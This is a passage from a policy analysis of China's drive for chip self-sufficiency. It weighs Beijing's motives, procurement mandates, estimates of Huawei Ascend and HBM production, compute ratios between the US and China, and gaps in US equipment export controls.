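RAND counts the provider's power to cut off a customer as an advantage of renting chips to China, but Xi sees that power as the problem. Wang and Delach's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, which reviewed state media and other commentary on Nvidia's H200, found that Chinese commentators already object to buying chips on these grounds. The newspaper *Economic Daily* argued that looser American rules could not restore trust, because firms would still worry about the next interruption. Other commentators feared hidden "backdoors" in the chips, or that developers would become tied to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. A company that rents its chips has even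 less protection than one that buys them if the supply stops.

Military needs are another reason to make chips at home, though public plans give few details. In Made in China 2025, the State Council wrote that manufacturers had to get better at supplying defence equipment. The House Select Committee puts a stronger military first among Beijing's motives, followed by resisting foreign pressure and giving the Party control over important technologies. Renting chips would meet only part of the military need, because some military uses require chips on hand.

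Beijing also wants a competitive chip industry across the whole production chain, including design, manufacturing, packaging, testing, equipment and materials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 Industrial Policies* (2020). This broad goal makes sense because a shortage at any one stage limits the output of finished chips.

The remaining motive, industrial growth, would persist even if Washington promised never to interrupt supply. China imported $304 billion worth of chips in 2019 (Chen, 2020, *Self-sufficiency rate of China's chip industry to reach 70%*). The State Council announced tax cuts for the industry in August 2020, when the government was aiming for 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2025. The 2015 advisory committee went further and named "dominating" the market for strategic products as one of the industry's purposes.

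Of China's reasons for making its own chips, only the fear of a cut-off depends directly on US actions. A reliable supply of American chips might reduce that fear, but China would still have its military and commercial reasons.

### Orders to buy Chinese

Subsidies help companies build fabs, but the fabs also need customers. Chinese AI developers have usually preferred Nvidia, whose software is more mature, so the government has pressured them in several ways to buy Chinese chips. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, lists criteria for "autonomous and controllable" technology, security reviews by the internet regulator, and environmental standards. In 2024 China's economic planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically ruled out Nvidia's H20. Rhodium thinks such rules show where the market is heading even if nobody enforces them.

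Press reports in late 2025 said that state-funded data centres could not use foreign AI chips, which is stricter than the rule that data centres buy mostly Chinese chips. They also said that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. In December 2025, *Economic Daily* wrote that domestic AI chips had been added to official procurement lists. According to Wang and Delach, the government was considering in early 2026 whether to require a quota of domestic chips with every H200 order.

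The pressure on chipmakers seems to have had some effect. The House Select Committee, citing Chinese and Taiwanese media, reports that domestic suppliers' share of the chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. The government promises in the 15th plan to buy more of China's own innovations and to improve its support for the first sales of new equipment. Those first sales matter because toolmakers learn what is wrong with a new machine when a fab tries to use it in production.

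Beijing has been careful not to push Chinese AI developers too hard to use domestic chips. Rhodium points out that heavy intervention could slow these developers as they try to keep up with American ones. The government has therefore directed simpler work towards Chinese chips while allowing some leading firms to import better ones.

Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, defended this combination in January 2026. "The purpose of importing is to catch up better," he told the state-owned newspaper *Global Times*, in the House Select Committee's translation, and he expected China eventually to draw level and even take the lead. Wallstreetcn's *Wei Shaojun from the China Semiconductor Industry Association talks about NVIDIA H200* (2026) reproduces the full interview, in which Wei is more favorable to trade than that quotation alone suggests. He welcomed a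 "reasonable flow" of computing power and said that imports would help research and healthcare. He also warned that the American relaxation might be a trick to make Chinese firms let down their guard.

Wei speaks for an industry association that would like to sell more chips, so his remarks are not government policy. But Trivium China's *Semiconductor industry veteran supports H200 chip imports* (2026) describes him as "highly influential with policymakers". His reasoning would apply equally to rented chips, which also let Chinese developers keep working while domestic suppliers improve.

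### Did American controls cause the drive?

Opponents of selling chips to China often argue that its push for self-reliance began too long ago for American sales to stop it. In the Washington Examiner's *Supercharging China's AI capabilities would be a mistake* (2025), Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack of the Heritage Foundation write that China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014 and would not slow down if the US sold it more chips. Just Security agrees that access to American chips would not meaningfully reduce the effort.

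Rhodium gives the controls a much larger role. It says the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's pursuit of self-reliance, and that keeping China dependent on American technology was "arguably viable" until then. Even so, Rhodium doubts that selling chips would restore that dependence, because Chinese leaders have now seen how it can hurt China and companies expect that US policy may change again.

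Caixin Global's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) dates the acceleration earlier, to after the US began restricting China's access to key technologies in 2018. If that is right, October 2022 is a poor dividing line, because the second round of the chip fund, Xi's speech on import substitution and the 70 percent target all came before it but after the US had begun to restrict Chinese companies. The clearest evidence that China's ambitions came before the restrictions is from 2014 to 2017. The original fund, Made in China 2025, the roadmap with its EUV machines, and the AI plan all date from those years, and together they are strong evidence.

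| | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 120 billion yuan planned in 2014; 204 billion in 2019 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| Goals for self-sufficiency | 50 percent by 2020, then 70 percent by 2025 | No single headline target for chips in the 15th plan, in Triolo's reading |
| Five-year plan | Chips as part of modernisation | "Unconventional measures" to remove bottlenecks |
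| Pressure on buyers | Attempts in 2020 to make companies adopt Chinese chips, according to Smith and Burack | Energy rules in 2024, then quotas for data centres and equipment |

The fund grew somewhat faster after the controls. Its first round eventually raised about 139 billion yuan, the second was 47 percent larger, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The fund is only part of the spending. Wang and Delach put the government's support for chipmaking at up to $70 billion. That figure may overlap with Smith and Burack's total, so the two can't be used to work out how much of the money came after 2022.

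Orders from Chinese fabs changed more sharply. According to the House Select Committee, China's share of ASML's DUV machine sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. This is consistent with a rush to buy before the rules tightened further, though China's share could also have risen because other customers bought less. The purchases show that China was building capacity quickly, but because the machines were foreign, they are little evidence of whether China's own toolmakers were making progress.

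The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the October 2022 controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after them, and demand for AI chips then soared around the world. Even without the controls, China would probably have spent more on these chips and mentioned AI much more often in its 15th plan.

Rhodium's argument is most convincing when applied to companies. The state had wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips for years, but the firms could get better ones from Nvidia. Export controls gave them a commercial reason to buy Chinese, which explains the hedging with Huawei's chips that Heim described. On this reading, China's goal predates the controls, but the controls created some of the demand its chipmakers needed.

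The October 2022 rules restricted AI chips and chipmaking equipment on the same day, so comparing the periods before and after cannot separate their effects. Rhodium notes that foreign toolmakers argue the equipment controls help Chinese rivals such as Naura and AMEC. If they are right, renting out chips while withholding equipment would leave much of the pressure on China in place. If the shortage of AI chips did more to change Chinese companies' behaviour, renting could relieve more of that pressure.

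### What a plan can prove

Official documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants and which industries will get money, but not of what those industries will achieve. The government tried several times to build a chip industry before 2014, but none of the attempts "really took hold", according to McKinsey's *Semiconductors in China*. More than ten years after the roadmap, the House Select Committee judges that Chinese suppliers still trail foreign ones in most of the equipment needed to make the best chips.

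The targets can be misleading. The roadmap projected that Chinese output would meet 41 percent of domestic demand in 2015, but this figure came from dividing $48.3 billion of output by a market of $118 billion, so it included chips that Chinese factories exported. Around the same time, McKinsey found that China imported more than 90 percent of the chips it consumed.

Results can also exceed the plan. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, notes that China added 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and 315 gigawatts in 2025, far more than the 14th plan called for. Chips may not follow the same pattern. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in the forum that the remaining obstacles to advanced chipmaking are engineering problems, and that the state can do little more to speed up the research. She thinks this is why so much of the new plan is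 about getting more work out of the chips China already has. The government wants to connect data centres into a national network, stop local officials from building unneeded centres, and move more companies to shared cloud services. By her figures, about 28 percent of Chinese computing uses the cloud, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States.

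## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make

Huawei, SMIC and the Chinese memory maker CXMT disclose little about their production of AI chips, so outsiders estimate it from factory capacity, the parts inside finished chips, trade records and satellite images. Their figures for 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 Huawei chips, partly because many of those chips contained foreign parts. There is more agreement that high-bandwidth memory limits production in 2026.

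### From wafers to finished chips

A fab prints circuits on round silicon wafers, normally 300 millimetres across, and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. A finished chip may contain more than one processor die, and packaging can fail too. The basic calculation is:

Finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

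This holds only if there is enough HBM. Otherwise the memory supply determines the number of chips, and the extra dies wait in storage.

Take the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip that uses HBM. According to a September 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, it has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter *d*, if each die has area *A*, is:

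Dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term removes the incomplete dies around the edge. For the 950DT the formula gives 143.

Yield is harder to find out. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and if defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−DA), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. In an illustration from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, the yield would be 12 percent for a die of 800 square millimetres and about 35 percent for the dies in the 950DT.

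For the number of wafers, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article, put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and more advanced chips at 60,000 a month in 2026. They call this conservative. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, so suppose that Huawei gets 10,000 wafers a month for the 950DT:

10,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 ≈ 6 million working dies a year

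6 million ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 2.4 million chips a year

The 0.8 is the packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories can supply Huawei with enough HBM for only about 240,000 of these chips in 2026, so the result is a tenth of what the processor dies would allow.

| Change to the example | Chips the dies allow | Chips the HBM allows | Finished chips |
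|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 million | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Die yield halves | 1.2 million | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Die yield doubles | 4.8 million | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| HBM supply doubles | 2.4 million | 480,000 | 480,000 |
| HBM supply grows tenfold | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
| HBM supply grows tenfold and die yield halves | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |

In this example, die yield would have to fall below 3.5 percent before it reduced the number of finished chips. Small changes in assumptions about memory have much larger effects. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the monthly HBM production forecast for each year only at the end of that year, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Together, these two assumptions reduce its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

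### The dispute over 2025

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites both figures. The House Select Committee treats 200,000 as the most Huawei could produce. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, its best chip at the time. Epoch AI's estimate is 800,000.

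McGuire also says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But in the SemiAnalysis article, Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM. McGuire's "aggressive" scenario of 800,000 chips in 2025 is about what SemiAnalysis actually expected.

Foreign parts could explain much of the gap between the estimates of 200,000 and 800,000 chips. Patel and colleagues count every Ascend that Huawei shipped, wherever the parts came from. Huawei had received 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, and Chinese companies had bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of them from Samsung. A 910C uses eight stacks, so that much HBM is enough for 1.6 million of them. Huawei could have shipped 800,000 chips in 2025 with very few Chinese-made dies. If American officials meant only chips that China could make itself, the two estimates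 may conflict less than they appear to.

Analysts still disagree substantially about how many dies SMIC makes for Huawei. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, more than Huawei had memory for. McGuire raises the possibility that TSMC made nearly all the dies in both chips and SMIC made few or none.

TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. This helps only a little in estimating China's production, because a teardown shows where the parts in a sample came from, and other 910Cs may contain SMIC dies.

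Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The site contains 910Bs and 910Cs. On paper, a 910C has about 0.8 of the computing power of an H100, so the site must have at least 100,000 Ascends. If one data centre has that many, a total of 200,000 for 2025 looks low, although some of its chips may date from 2024. The evidence favours the higher estimate for chips that Huawei shipped, but how many it could have made without foreign parts is much less certain.

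### Three million dies from TSMC

US rules have barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. According to the House Select Committee, Huawei got around them through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered nearly three million dies from TSMC as if they were for its own products. Researchers discovered this in October 2024, when they found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC has since faced a possible $1 billion penalty.

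SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these chips together have the computing power of about a million H100s. That is more computing power than Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Huawei spent only about $500 million on the wafers.

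Keeping chipmaking machines out of China achieves much less if a Chinese designer can order the same chips from a fab in Taiwan. To be effective, a policy that restricts Chinese chipmaking therefore also needs to limit what foreign foundries make for Chinese customers.

BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Until then, fabs had largely relied on what customers told them about their designs. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains the new procedure, which applies to processor chips made at 16/14 nm or on a more advanced process. The fab needs an export licence unless an approved or authorised designer, an approved packaging company, or the fab itself (if it does the packaging) confirms that the chip is too weak to fall under the controls. A designer headquartered in China cannot be approved or authorised, so it needs an approved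 packaging company outside China to provide that confirmation. Fabs must also check their design customers and report on them to BIS.

The main test is the number of transistors, with a limit of about 30 to 40 billion depending on whether the chip has HBM and when the fab exports it. The House Select Committee objects that a Chinese designer can stay just under the transistor limit, or leave out HBM, and still get a chip whose performance exceeds US export limits. It wants BIS to remove these exceptions.

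Huawei may also still be getting other parts from TSMC. Patel and colleagues, writing eight months after BIS issued the rule, believed that Huawei was using shell companies to obtain network switches and data centre processors, including some made on TSMC's 5 nm process. AI systems need these parts alongside AI chips, and ordering them from TSMC leaves SMIC more capacity to make Ascends.

### Huawei's output in 2026

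Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The *Wall Street Journal* has reported that Huawei expects to make the same number. Epoch AI calculates its total by adding up the sources of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably from CXMT |
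| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM from Samsung's old stock and from smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese firm XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and only 16 percent have Chinese HBM. The chips with foreign memory provide roughly 43 percent of the computing power, because the 910C is faster on paper than the 950. Many of the 910C's dies also came from TSMC. Epoch AI infers the smuggling figures from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and acknowledges that these figures are speculative.

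In 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was close to Epoch AI's current one. The main difference is the 950PR, which appears to use cheaper, slower memory, an option Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer. The 950PR has let Huawei make many more chips, but it is less useful for other work.

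Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it still can't meet demand, according to Peddie (2026), *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

Outsiders know less about Huawei's Chinese competitors. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are increasing production of their own chips and compete with Huawei for memory. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028. The remaining 25 percent in 2026 would be enough for about 70,000 chips with as much memory as the smaller version of the 950DT. Cambricon and the others could make more by using old stock, smuggled HBM or slower memory.

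### SMIC's yields and costs

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20 percent denser than N+3, and thinks SMIC will not get past the equivalent of 5 nm before 2030 because it lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

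Multipatterning with DUV machines is also expensive. According to an Asia Society commentary, SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yield is reportedly about a third as high. At that yield, SMIC would have to process about three times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working dies of a given size.

Huawei seems to have adapted its designs to these limits. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950's dies are about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone chip illustration, a wafer would provide enough working dies for 7 of the 910Cs or 25 of the 950s. The 950 has about two-thirds of the 910C's computing power on paper, so Huawei would get more than twice as much computing power from a wafer of 950s. This helps explain why the 950, Huawei's 2026 chip, is slower than its predecessor. McGuire took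 that drop in speed as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling.

Huawei had made a similar compromise with the 910B, which CSET found has fewer active processing cores than the original 910, probably because SMIC had poor yields or limited capacity. A designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die. The defect formula treats every such die as lost, so it probably understates SMIC's usable output.

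### Why memory is the bottleneck

An HBM stack consists of several memory dies on top of a base die, which routes data in and out. *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria 2025) examines the obstacles to making and joining these parts. Joining them is difficult because one bad connection can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 95 percent chance of bonding properly, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks and 54 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

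CXMT was making HBM2 in late 2025, more than two generations behind the three large producers. It has been moving to HBM3 with a bonding method that SK Hynix spent years refining. Some experts told Zakaria that CXMT's yield for HBM3 would probably stay below 40 percent until the second half of 2026. He thinks CXMT's current problems come mostly from inexperience, since Chinese toolmakers already offer machines for several of the critical steps and export controls do not cover the bonding equipment. He expects the lack of EUV machines to become a serious obstacle only after HBM4.

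CXMT is therefore likely to make a lot more HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis forecasts in which the company goes from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone would rise from the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. The 2028 figure is only slightly higher than Huawei's 2026 output from all sources, because in 2026 it is also using up the stockpile of foreign HBM.

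This supports the view that banning Chinese firms from renting US chips would do little to increase Chinese chip production in the next year or two, because Huawei already lacks enough memory to fill its orders. By 2028, the extra demand could increase production more.

Smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could ease the shortage in the meantime. In an extreme case that Epoch AI itself calls implausible, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply it. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output that year. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion.

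For 2030, Epoch AI offers a much rougher, optimistic scenario in which Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. China would need to process two million memory wafers a month by the end of that year, 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei's output would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Chinese and American chips compared

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
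|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8 |

Nvidia's B300 has almost seven times the processing power of the 950DT but only twice the memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth matters most when a model is writing an answer. Epoch AI guesses that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips would offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 would offer more than three times as much processing power per dollar.

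Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed about 60 percent as well as an H100. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But communication between distant chips is slower, and each system uses a lot of scarce hardware. All the 950DT chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill about 39 SuperPoDs.

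Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, and that Huawei will sell 1.5 million, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's total would be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent given the uncertainty in the estimates.

McGuire expected Huawei to have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in late 2027. Huawei has since moved part of that launch forward. It plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is improving its chips faster than Huawei, and both McGuire and Epoch AI expect Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's.

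Epoch AI also separates the effects of memory supply and chip design. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of nearly 200 to 1. In 2028 the figures would be 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 to 1. As the memory shortage eases, Huawei's slow processors account for more of the gap, and SMIC's lack of EUV machines is one of the main reasons they are slow.

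### The ten-to-one ratio

A country's computing power depends on the chips it has accumulated as well as the ones it makes each year. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the US has roughly 10 times as much compute as China, with a likely range of 9 to 12. They define a country's compute as its stock of AI chips weighted by how effective each chip is. China's total includes imported and smuggled chips as well as Chinese-made ones, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

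Other ways of counting give different ratios. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also counts by location. Of the computing power sold since 2022, 72 percent has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. An American company's chips in Malaysia count towards the US total in the first comparison but not in the second.

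Smuggling adds a lot of uncertainty to estimates of how many AI chips China has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China.

Rented chips could change the ratio even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s from American cloud providers. The upper figure is roughly what would be left after American AI developers had rented what they need, so it is an upper limit and probably far above the real number. If the United States has the equivalent of 16 million H100s and China has 1.6 million, moving just 670,000 from the American total to the Chinese one would reduce the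 ratio from 10 to 1 to less than 7 to 1.

The choice of definition could affect export policy. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House Select Committee, has proposed allowing chip exports to China only while American data centres have at least ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. If officials counted chips by location or owner, the American chips that Chinese companies rent would not add to China's total, however many they rented. Counting by user would include those chips, and rentals alone might then be enough to stop the exports.

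## Equipment sales and whether the controls have held back Chinese factories

The fabs that make Huawei's chips run largely on foreign machines. The United States and its allies have kept all EUV machines out of China, which is one of the main reasons Chinese AI chips are slow. But they have sold China so much other equipment that it has been the world's largest market for chipmaking machines four years in a row, according to the House Select Committee. How far Washington can hold back Chinese chipmaking depends on whether it can make its other controls work as well as the one on EUV.

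### Printing fine circuits without EUV

A printing machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest lines it can print in one pass depend on the light and the optics:

Smallest line width = k × λ ÷ NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the fab's process, and 0.28 is about as low as fabs get in practice. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines about 40 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an NA of 0.33, which brings the limit down to about 11 nanometres.

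The closest wires in a 7 nm chip are roughly 40 nanometres apart, centre to centre. A single DUV pass can print lines no closer than 80 nanometres, so the fab prints one set of lines and then another set between them. Finer layers need more passes. Each pass has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and adds etching, deposition and inspection.

The extra passes lower yield, as an invented example shows. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers, an EUV machine prints each in one pass, a DUV machine needs four, and every pass ruins 1 percent of the dies. The EUV fab makes 10 passes and keeps 0.99^10, or 90 percent, of its dies, while the DUV fab makes 40 and keeps 67 percent. Those layers also take four times as long on the DUV fab's printing machines, so it needs more machines to produce the same number of wafers.

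The extra steps in multipatterning gave the US more equipment to restrict. In December 2024 BIS added many etching, deposition and inspection machines to its controls, and wrote in the rules that the aim was often to make multipatterning harder. Officials told CSIS that the controls would have the most effect once allies adopted them too.

### How EUV stayed out of China

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch to stop the sale, and the Dutch government did not renew the licence when it expired in mid-2019. The United States didn't need a new law to block the sale, because only ASML made the machines and the Dutch government, which was friendly to Washington, licensed their export.

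The House Select Committee considers the ban on EUV machines the model for other controls. The US and the Netherlands blocked sales to every Chinese buyer before China had any of the machines. The committee says China still cannot produce 5 nm chips at scale. Its claim that SMIC has yet to make advanced processor chips in volume is too strong, because the same report describes Chinese fabs sustaining 7 nm production for phones and AI chips. The ban has made advanced chips expensive and scarce in China, but it has not stopped SMIC from making them.

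The committee also cites an estimate by Georgia Adamson and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the US and its partners have 35 to 38 times as much capacity for advanced processor chips as China, after adjusting for quality. China was already behind when the export controls began, so they don't account for the whole gap.

China has been trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had completed a prototype earlier that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

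Besides generating the light, an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors and has to run day and night without losing accuracy. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. A Chinese team could be faster because it knows that the design works and can hire people who have built it. Even if it meets the 2028 target, fabs would still need many reliable machines before EUV made much difference to China's output.

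### What China bought instead

The committee's earlier investigation, *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), examined the sales of five toolmakers: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the toolmakers' products and services in 2024, about two-thirds more than in 2022. Most of these sales were legal. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the toolmakers' top customers between 2022 and 2024.

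The surge was especially large in DUV machines, and China's share of ASML's DUV sales reached 70 percent in 2024. The committee blames the Biden administration for not extending countrywide controls to these and other machines that China cannot make. According to CSIS, US countrywide controls on DUV cover only machines that perform at least as well as ASML's Twinscan NXT:2000i. Fabs can also use ASML's less advanced immersion machines, which print through a film of water, for multipatterning.

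China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen. It was about a fifth in 2026, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), compared with more than a third in 2024. (The 70 percent figure covered only DUV sales, so it is not comparable.) The fall does not prove that the controls have started to work, because Chinese fabs had stocked up in previous years and the AI boom has increased ASML's sales to everyone else.

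Some of the machines China bought during the surge are used only for ordinary chips, but the fabs can move much of that equipment to advanced production.

### Why controls on named fabs leak

The US restricts sales of most equipment only when the buyer is a particular company or the equipment is for a particular purpose, so an exporter has to know who the customer is and what it will make. Under a countrywide control, the exporter only has to know that the machine is going to China.

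The authorities can be slow to react when a Chinese chipmaker advances. Reuters reported in early 2026 that Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai chipmaker, was preparing a 7 nm production line. As of April, Huali was not on the Entity List, the US list of companies that need special licences, and American allies had not restricted it either. The House Select Committee warns that by the time governments agree the fab is advanced, it may already have all the machines it needs.

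Customers can also lie about who is buying equipment and what it is for. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to keep buying American equipment. Analysts at SemiAnalysis argued that toolmakers could sell almost anything they offered to China, because a 28 nm fab could plausibly buy most of the machines used for 7 nm production. Checking afterwards is difficult because American officials need Beijing's permission to visit a Chinese fab, can wait months for it, and are escorted during the visit.

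CSIS notes that the strictest rules in the October 2022 package barred American companies from knowingly supplying almost anything to fabs making advanced chips, but it does not think these rules were the most effective. A large part of the problem is that they applied only to companies that knew they were supplying such a fab, and a supplier that asks few questions is less likely to know.

BIS has used countrywide controls sparingly because they block sales to the many Chinese fabs that make only ordinary chips, and foreign toolmakers lose that income. Smugglers can also evade these controls by moving machines across a border. But a printing machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to install it, so it is much harder to smuggle than a box of AI chips.

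For AI, the most serious gap in the controls may be in memory. As of April 2026, CXMT, which makes most of the Chinese HBM that Huawei uses, was not on the Entity List. The December 2024 rules extended countrywide controls to advanced machines that make the vertical connections in HBM stacks. But a memory fab also needs a lot of general equipment, and the rules for much of it depend on the buyer. The worldwide memory shortage is also helping CXMT. The committee says that Qualcomm, Dell and HP have approved it as a supplier, which could help fund further expansion.

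### Servicing and upgrades

Advanced chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at fabs full-time to calibrate machines and replace parts. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this in advanced Chinese fabs, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are, even for machines they can no longer sell there.

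Some experts believe that Chinese fabs' machines would stop working within a year without help from toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. ChinaTalk is more sceptical, because most of the engineers who do this work in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. If the toolmakers had to leave, the fabs could hire these engineers directly, though ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands.

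Parts are harder to replace than engineers. The lasers that produce a DUV machine's light wear out, and the main suppliers are Gigaphoton in Japan and Cymer, which ASML owns. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply them instead. Unauthorised suppliers already make copies of many other parts. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody really knows how long the machines would last.

Chinese fabs have also been upgrading their older DUV machines, using second-hand components and engineers from outside companies, according to a December 2025 *Financial Times* report cited by the House Select Committee. The upgrades were enough to sustain 7 nm production without any newly restricted machines. This weakens limits based on a machine's performance when it leaves the factory.

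### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

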